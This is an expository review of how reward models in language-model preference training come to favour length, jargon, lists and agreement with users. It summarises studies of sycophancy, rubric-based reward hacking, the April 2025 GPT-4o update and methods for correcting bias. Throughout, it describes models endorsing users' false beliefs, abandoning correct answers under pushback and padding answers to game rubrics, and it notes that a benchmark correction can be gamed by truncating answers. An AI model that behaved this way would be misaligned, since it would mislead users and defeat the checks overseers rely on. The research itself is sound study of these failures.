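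The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Jargon did not raise the models' scores overall, but it should have lowered them if the models had matched people's preferences.

A policy can also overuse lists even when the reward model matches people's preferences about structure. If people prefer a list 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and at β = 0.25 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by 9⁴, or 6,561. Unless the reward model scores prose higher on the questions that call for it, people who want prose will almost never get it.

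The human judgements have weaknesses. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. For length, the reported agreement rate implies that the three annotators were unanimous on only about one pair in six, excluding ties and fully split votes. The majority vote on any single pair is therefore unreliable, though the overall preference for the shorter version is clear. The rewrites also didn't isolate traits perfectly. In the paper's example of lengthening, "reduces stress" becomes "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress", which adds jargon as well as words. All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons, Skywork, so their results aren't independent.

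Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 of those comparisons for the source of the errors. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. Even a preference as slight as the one for jargon can dominate a policy when β is small. On the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had one of the traits (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

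The imbalance in the data could plausibly explain why reward models prefer structure and jargon, but it does not seem to explain their preference for length. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. The reward models must have learned to prefer padded answers in some less direct way.

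To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on these pairs, keeping the original chosen answer as the preferred one. Training on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per trait reduced the models' disagreement with people by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. After this training, the models chose longer versions about 15 points less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved.

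Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, within the margin of error. A rise would be expected because the answer with the trait always loses in the training pairs, even though people often like lists. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected models, so the models' effect on actual answers is unknown.

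### What training does to length

Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO, and the answers grew longer on all three data sets. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. At equal length, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit. Because training had left few answers of the old lengths on WebGPT and Stack, they repeated the measurement with three times the KL penalty. The remaining shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

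Next they replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. They used language models as simulated judges to compare the policy's answers before and after training.

| Training reward | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

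By this measure, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons was no more useful than a token count. But the judges may have favoured long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, which could partly explain the near-tie. The last row also shows that length alone was not enough. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers sampled from the policy before training were longer on average than answers from the policy trained on the formula, but still did worse. Without the KL penalty, the formula's win rates on these two data sets fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive to write more.

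The covariance identity applies to length too, with average length in place of a trait's share. Under weak optimisation, average length rises by roughly

ρ · σ_length · σ_reward / β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, and the two σs are their standard deviations. At ρ = 0.72, length accounts for about half of the variance in reward. Adding training pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt reduced ρ to 0.35 on WebGPT, and the trained policy's answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230. On RLCD the same method reduced ρ from 0.67 to 0.43, yet answers grew to 112 tokens instead of 94.

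These results come from LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters and are now partly out of date. Developers have since curated preference data to counter length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newer reward models even penalise verbose correct answers, while an older one still rewards them. The claim that nearly all improvement comes from length also doesn't hold for every model. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Answers became 39% to 45% longer, and win rates against GPT-4 rose by 4.7 to 8.3 points, depending on model size. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length, the gains were still 3.2 to 7.0 points, so at least two thirds of the improvement remained.

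### Length can carry information

Hu and colleagues object to treating length as a spurious feature. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information the answer contains. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer could not be predicted from the question. In their account, length matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

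Hu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 compare answers with its own ordinary ones. Answers made by pasting the same text three times, which triples the length without adding information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often, although the researchers kept their estimated information close to that of the ordinary answers. When the researchers varied the amount of information without asking for anything undesirable, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

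The result depends on the assumption that quality is the sum of these two parts, and telling a model to be detailed may improve its answers in other ways. Still, it fits what Bharadwaj and colleagues found with human judges. People preferred answers that GPT-4 wrote to be thorough, but rejected about two thirds of those that GPT-4o had stretched. Reward models tended to favour both kinds. All ten that Hu and colleagues examined scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, and the four Skywork models scored the stretched version higher in 60% of pairs. Length is useful evidence that an answer is informative, but reward models are worse than people at recognising when it is misleading.

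A reward model's preference for longer answers can lead to overoptimisation during training. Once answers cover everything the user needs, extra words only take up the user's time, but the policy will keep adding them if the proxy reward still rises with length.

### A separate head for length

*ODIN* proposes removing length from the reward while the reward model is being trained. The model gets two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal features. One is meant to represent quality and the other length. Training and use then work as follows:

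1. The usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two heads, so together they have to predict people's choices.
2. A second loss, |ρ(r_quality, length)| − ρ(r_length, length), pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one.
3. A third loss makes the two heads' weight vectors perpendicular. Chen and colleagues also fix the scale of the weights, because otherwise the quality head could satisfy both extra losses by shrinking to zero.
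4. During policy training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality head.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then used ODIN to train policies with PPO and with a simpler algorithm, and compared them, at similar answer lengths, with policies trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the ODIN policies better at all but the shortest lengths. Eight college students also preferred them, though they had instructions to value brevity.

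Length can still affect the choice between two answers when the correlation is near zero. By the same calculation as before, the quality head picked the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, down from 78% but still above the 66% for people. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%. This is probably because ODIN measures correlation over batches that mix different prompts, whereas people compare answers to the same prompt. Forcing the correlation to zero may also discard some of the legitimate information that length carries. Cruder corrections can have side effects too. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty shortened answers but made the policy overconfident.

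### Length-controlled win rates

The same bias distorts the tests that developers use to compare finished models. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo judge its answers against a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

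Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term).

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2 and the length term is 0.6. The raw win rate is then σ(0.8), or 69%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

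With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). However, the method creates a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut weak answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes their losses to length. This raised one GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9%, but only to 12.2% after Dubois and colleagues added a safeguard.

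Hu and colleagues found that correcting for length moved automatic scores further from human judgement. GPT-4's concise answers had a win rate of 10.8% with human judges, 16.0% with the raw automatic score and 35.2% with the length-controlled score. For its detailed answers, the rates were 61.6%, 65.8% and 54.1%. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length band. With this method, the win rates from human and GPT-4 judges differed by about one percentage point.

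The two sets of results are compatible because they apply to different purposes. Length control helps when ranking models, since asking a model for more detail should not change its rank. But a prediction of whether users will like a particular answer should account for everything in it, including information that takes extra words.

### Rubrics reward additions

Rubrics can also encourage a policy to write longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a strong language model checking its answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models then compared the trained model with the original. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness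 fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces the verbosity to how the rubrics assign points. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight. Adding a sentence can satisfy such a criterion but never violate it. If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of meeting a given criterion, a 10-sentence answer meets it 65% of the time and a 20-sentence answer 88% of the time. Reward then tends to rise with length even if the checker applies every criterion correctly.

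After training, answers met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but did worse on criteria about what to leave out. A standard disclaimer at the end of every answer can satisfy some of the required items, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. Criteria that penalise unwanted content can reduce this kind of exploitation, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but someone has to anticipate what the policy will add.

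## Why do reward models favour answers that agree with the user?

An answer that confirms a reader's mistake leaves the reader more confident of something false. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. The user might state the belief ("I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure") or imply it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Errors that a model would make without that hint don't count.

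Many writers use "sycophancy" more broadly, to include flattery, emotional validation or a reluctance to question how the user has framed a problem. None of these requires a factual error, so a preference for them is harder to call a mistake. Someone who has just lost a job may reasonably want a sympathetic answer, but it doesn't help to confirm someone's mistaken suspicion that muscle turns into fat.

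### What people and preference models choose

Researchers had already found sycophancy in artificial tests where users stated a view when introducing themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic evidence that human preferences contribute to it. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

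Sharma and colleagues studied which traits people favour in answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic data set of helpfulness judgements. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted people's choices from these traits alone. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

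No single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But a six-point effect turns an even choice into 56 to 44, and strong optimisation can amplify that difference.

Users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs need not be sycophantic. To test for sycophancy more directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a benchmark of common false beliefs and a podcast about health fads, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for comments. The possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user.

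The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Some of that may be a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no details. The agreeing answers usually lost to corrections that included an explanation, but they won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Crowd workers, five for each pair of answers, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so on unfamiliar subjects they had to go by how convincing the answers sounded.

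The comparison favoured sycophantic answers because Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts, but did not select the explained corrections this way. They wanted to imitate a highly capable sycophant, so the 45% does not estimate how often the preference model errs on ordinary answers.

Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated mistakes about poems more often and more often slanted its feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. Sharma and colleagues also tried adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the dialogue given to the preference model. Best-of-N sampling consistently produced less sycophantic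 answers with this request than without it. The preference model could evidently tell truthful answers from agreeable ones better than its usual scores suggested.

They then drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no better answer was available. The Claude 2 preference model selected one about 75% of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, the preference model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

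### How biased choices become a biased reward

By the covariance identity, training increases sycophancy when agreement correlates positively with exp(r/β) across the reference policy's answers. Shapira and colleagues trace this condition to the labels. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the possible answers can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correction, give direct evidence about this difference.

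Suppose the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly and the data are unlimited. In every mixed pair, the difference in learned reward then equals log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that people choose the agreeing answer. Averaging over all mixed pairs gives

average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting = average of log(P/(1 − P)).

The average log-odds on the right therefore decide which way weak optimisation moves the policy.

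Average log-odds depend on how strong each preference is, as well as which answer people prefer. Suppose that, in pairs where only one answer agrees with the user, people choose that answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers receive lower rewards on average. Similarly, a few overwhelming preferences for agreement can outweigh a mild general preference for correction.

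Here too, stronger optimisation can reverse whether the share of agreeing answers rises or falls. If all corrections in this example score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.41. The share of agreeing answers starts at 20%. It falls very slightly at β = 20 but rises to 53% with the stronger optimisation at β = 0.25.

Balancing the data politically would not remove this bias. People can favour answers that agree with the user whether the user supports or opposes a policy, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then favour whichever view the user expressed.

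Since real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with a margin for error. If the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, so people would have to favour agreement by about 56 to 44 before the theorem guaranteed that the reward does too. The margin is needed because the average log-odds and the fitted reward can favour different answers. In one constructed case with four answers and inconsistent preferences, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best Bradley–Terry fit favours correction.

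The theory also lets each answer's score vary independently, whereas a network scores answers using features they share. From pairs where both answers agree with the user, the network might learn that people like a warm tone. It might then favour agreement because agreeing answers are usually warmer, even if people showed no bias in pairs where only one answer agreed.

Annotators may prefer agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder or because they share the user's misconception. The second cause should be strongest when annotators judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent annotators, but they did not test this. Writing the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers in the misconception experiment sometimes chose the sycophantic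 answer to prompts they had not written.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user either added a guess or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

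Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so optimisation should make the policy more truthful on those.

To check this, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is unsurprising given the identity, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to answers that a model writes without instructions to agree. The same language model also became more sycophantic after training with PPO.

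The 30–40% figure is rough. The instructions to agree or to correct probably changed tone and length as well, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for either. Some prompts also contained no misconception, so favouring agreement on them is not an error. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user guesses the correct answer.

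### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This is sycophancy in the wider sense, since much of it involved no factual claim.

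OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

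The covariance calculation shows how a generally useful signal can encourage agreement. As in an ensemble, the covariances with the separate rewards combine according to their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary signal and +0.06 with the user ratings. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of −0.012, so weak optimisation discourages agreement. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the total to +0.004, so the same optimisation encourages it. OpenAI has not published its weights or separate tests of each change, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

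Several of OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. The trial was therefore poorly suited to finding a gap between what users liked and what was good for them. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

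The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophantic rewards. The update is consistent with their conjecture but doesn't test it, because too many other things changed at the same time.

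### How much comes from preference training?

A reward that favours agreement isn't necessarily the main source of a model's sycophancy. Before preference training, a model normally goes through pretraining on large amounts of text, then supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer as the user's objections became more forceful. The second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a questionable premise.

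| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
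| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These numbers are evidence against the common view that preference training makes models sycophantic, at least for small open models. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the developers of all three models used DPO or a related method, which has no separate reward network. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy seen after fine-tuning may therefore have come from bias in another company's preference data.

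In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer when the user objects, and suggest that the two may have different causes. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models already deferred to claims in the prompt after pretraining, and a professor's claim influenced their answers more than an unreliable stranger's. Giving up an answer under objection was largely absent after pretraining but appeared in every model with further training. In Tülu 3 this behaviour peaked after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

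The finding about objections seems to conflict with the table, where pretrained models abandon correct answers most often. The methods probably explain some of the difference. Yao and colleagues sent one objection and read the model's probabilities for the lettered options, whereas Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge free-text replies to a series of escalating rebuttals. Yao and colleagues also show that the number of changed answers can be a misleading measure of the user's influence. Later training made models much more confident in their first answers, so a user's suggestion could influence them as much as before but change fewer answers.

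### Misread labels or biased labels?

A reward model could favour answers that agree with the user because it learned the wrong pattern from sound labels, or because the labels themselves were biased towards agreement. More comparisons or a better network could fix the first problem but not the second.

There is good evidence that the labels themselves are biased towards agreement. The regression on 15,000 human choices, which involved no reward model, found that matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to be chosen. Yang and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't, then scored training examples by how far they moved that activity in the agreeing direction. In the preference data of all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. In the rewriting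 experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people also favoured agreeable versions, at least as much as reward models did.

Reward models' errors in predicting people's choices also contribute, because the models and people in that experiment still often disagreed on individual pairs. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues can't show how much each cause contributes, because they assume that the reward matches people's choices as closely as a Bradley–Terry model can. Their experiment can't show this either, because no people judged the agreeing and correcting answers. Researchers could measure how much of the reward gap came from the labels by asking people to choose between the answers in those same pairs and comparing the average log-odds of their choices with the gap.

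For now, biased labels look like the better explanation of the average tilt towards agreement, with misreading adding errors on particular answers. Some annotators may like agreement for its own sake, while others want the truth but can't recognise it. The crowd workers who judged the misconceptions mostly chose the correction when the question was easy, which suggests that many of them wanted the truth. Giving them sources to check, or help from experts, might improve their labels without changing what they value.

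### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't fix the labels, they can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt. In the notation used here, it is

λ = β · log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if that is negative, where each m is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers of that kind. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m_agree/m_correct, and the penalty divides them by exactly the same factor. In the earlier example with scores of 0.41, the penalty is 0.38 at β = 0.25 and zero at β = 20, where training was already making agreement slightly rarer.

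This correction gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among those no more sycophantic than the reference policy. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group of answers unchanged, so the policy still learns to prefer a clear correction of the user to a muddled one. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ that keeps sycophancy from rising on average.

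The smallest penalty only stops the model from agreeing with users' misconceptions more often. If a model already agrees with 80% of them after fine-tuning, the rate stays at 80%. For models like those that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the problem would remain. A larger penalty could lower the rate, but it would also move the policy farther from the RLHF result.

Shapira and colleagues did not try the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 workshop paper by Papadatos and Freedman, *Linear probe penalties reduce LLM sycophancy*, as evidence that the general approach can work. That paper used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to detect agreement. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic, although linear probes have since failed on sycophancy in other reward models.

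Penalising agreement with a user's false belief requires a detector that recognises when an answer endorses the belief, and someone or something to establish that the belief is false. A penalty on all agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Endorsement can also be hard to spot, because an answer can support a false belief by choosing which facts to mention, without ever stating the belief. If the detector misses such answers, the penalty favours them over open agreement, and the policy can learn to give them instead.

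## Can a known bias be removed from a reward model?

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding points for its quality, its length and how confident it sounds. Three answers to the same question score as follows.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Reward | Reward without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

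B wins, although A is the better answer. A developer who notices the preference for length can remove length from the score, but then C wins, and the quality of the winning answer falls from 2 to 1. Removing confidence as well would make A win, but nobody has a complete list of the traits to remove from a real reward model.

The covariance calculation shows when this happens. If the developer subtracts λ times the length from the reward r, weak optimisation changes average confidence by about

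(Cov_ref(confidence, r) − λ · Cov_ref(confidence, length)) / β.

If confident answers tend to be short, confidence has a negative covariance with length, so the corrected reward favours confidence more than the original did. With A, B and C equally likely and λ = 1, the covariance between confidence and the reward rises from 0 to 1. Real answers could easily show the same pattern, because hedging makes an answer longer.

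### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution, and they produced it in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting with four random seeds.

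As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the damage came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning alone.

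The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the drop in accuracy. A model trained to write less may also leave out steps that help it find the answer. It is also unclear how much length bias the reward model had. Fein and colleagues found that it already penalised verbose answers to mathematics problems, though its scores rose somewhat with length across a broader set of answers (a rank correlation of 0.27). The penalty may have pushed a roughly neutral reward model into preferring short answers. If so, the result is still a warning to developers, who often add length penalties without first measuring the bias.

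In the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. An increase might have been expected, because Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between short answers and sycophancy. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster was in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for the model and the prompt. However, this measure of sycophancy differs from the one in the training experiment, and when the eight models gave a plain verdict on the posts instead of an open-ended answer, the link with length was too weak to be reliable.

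### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. They check that the reward no longer correlates with the trait and that the reward model still picks the right answer as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer.

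The proof assumes that traits follow a normal distribution and that rewards are weighted sums of those traits, which makes the formula above exact at every β. Subtracting λ times the length from the reward changes average confidence by −λ · Cov_ref(confidence, length)/β and average quality by −λ · Cov_ref(quality, length)/β. Both covariances are taken over the reference policy's answers, so measuring them on a test set of answers from other sources can give the wrong values.

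| In the reference policy, longer answers are | Effect of subtracting length |
|---|---|
| worse, and equally confident | Quality rises, confidence stays the same |
| worse, and less confident | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| better, and less confident | Quality falls and confidence rises |
| better, and equally confident | Quality falls, confidence stays the same |

Only the first case is a clean success. The third is harmful substitution, and the last is overcorrection. All four cases can have the same reward model, correction, true reward and test set, and therefore the same test scores. For example, the same length correction could help a policy that pads its answers but harm a terse policy whose longer answers contain more information.

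The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are, and it rests on assumptions that Lamparth and colleagues call fragile for real text. One is that each trait can vary while the others stay fixed, yet a very short answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks. They also compare exact optimal policies, which real training only approaches. The theorem concerns test answers that don't come from the reference policy. A developer who sampled answers from the reference policy could measure the covariances directly and predict the effect of weak optimisation fairly well. This would help less under strong optimisation, because the answers that come to dominate may be too rare to appear in the sample.

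Tests of ranking accuracy also don't measure the size of the rewards. Removing a trait from the reward usually changes how widely the rewards are spread. A narrower spread acts like a larger β, so the policy will show less of every rewarded trait, good or bad. A developer could easily mistake this weaker optimisation for a successful correction.

Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and then subtracts the curve. Across five reward models and all prompts together, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts from AlpacaEval, the four newer reward models all ended up preferring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger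 than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same four preferred longer answers more strongly than before. The correction lowered AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. It also lowered one reward model's accuracy in choosing answers to the mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

A survey covered 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, although the evidence for two of the five came from the surveyors' own retests. Studies of another 12 reported that the optimised policy improved, but did not measure enough of its other traits to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true quality had changed. None of the studies measured the resulting policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is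 likely to affect it. The survey shows that the claims of success lack evidence, but it does not show that the methods fail.

### Taking a direction out of the activations

The survey and one of the 30 methods it covers share some authors. Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both *Reward Bias Substitution* and *One Bias After Another*, so the two papers are not independent evidence, though the later survey criticizes the earlier method.

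Fein and colleagues aimed to correct reward models without retraining them, by changing the internal activations from which the models compute the reward. They studied five open reward models. Three came from Skywork and had similar training but different underlying language models. One came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

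To find the direction that represents length, for example, they collect short and long correct answers to the same questions. They record the final layer's activations at the end of each answer, average them within each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. For a new answer with activations h, the corrected activations are

h − α(p·h)p,

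where α is the share of the direction to remove, normally 1. If the reward is a weighted sum w·h, the correction changes it to

r − α(p·h)(w·p).

This method also subtracts one trait from the reward, where p·h is the reward model's internal measure of the trait and w·p is the trait's weight in the reward. It should work when a single direction captures the bias and little else.

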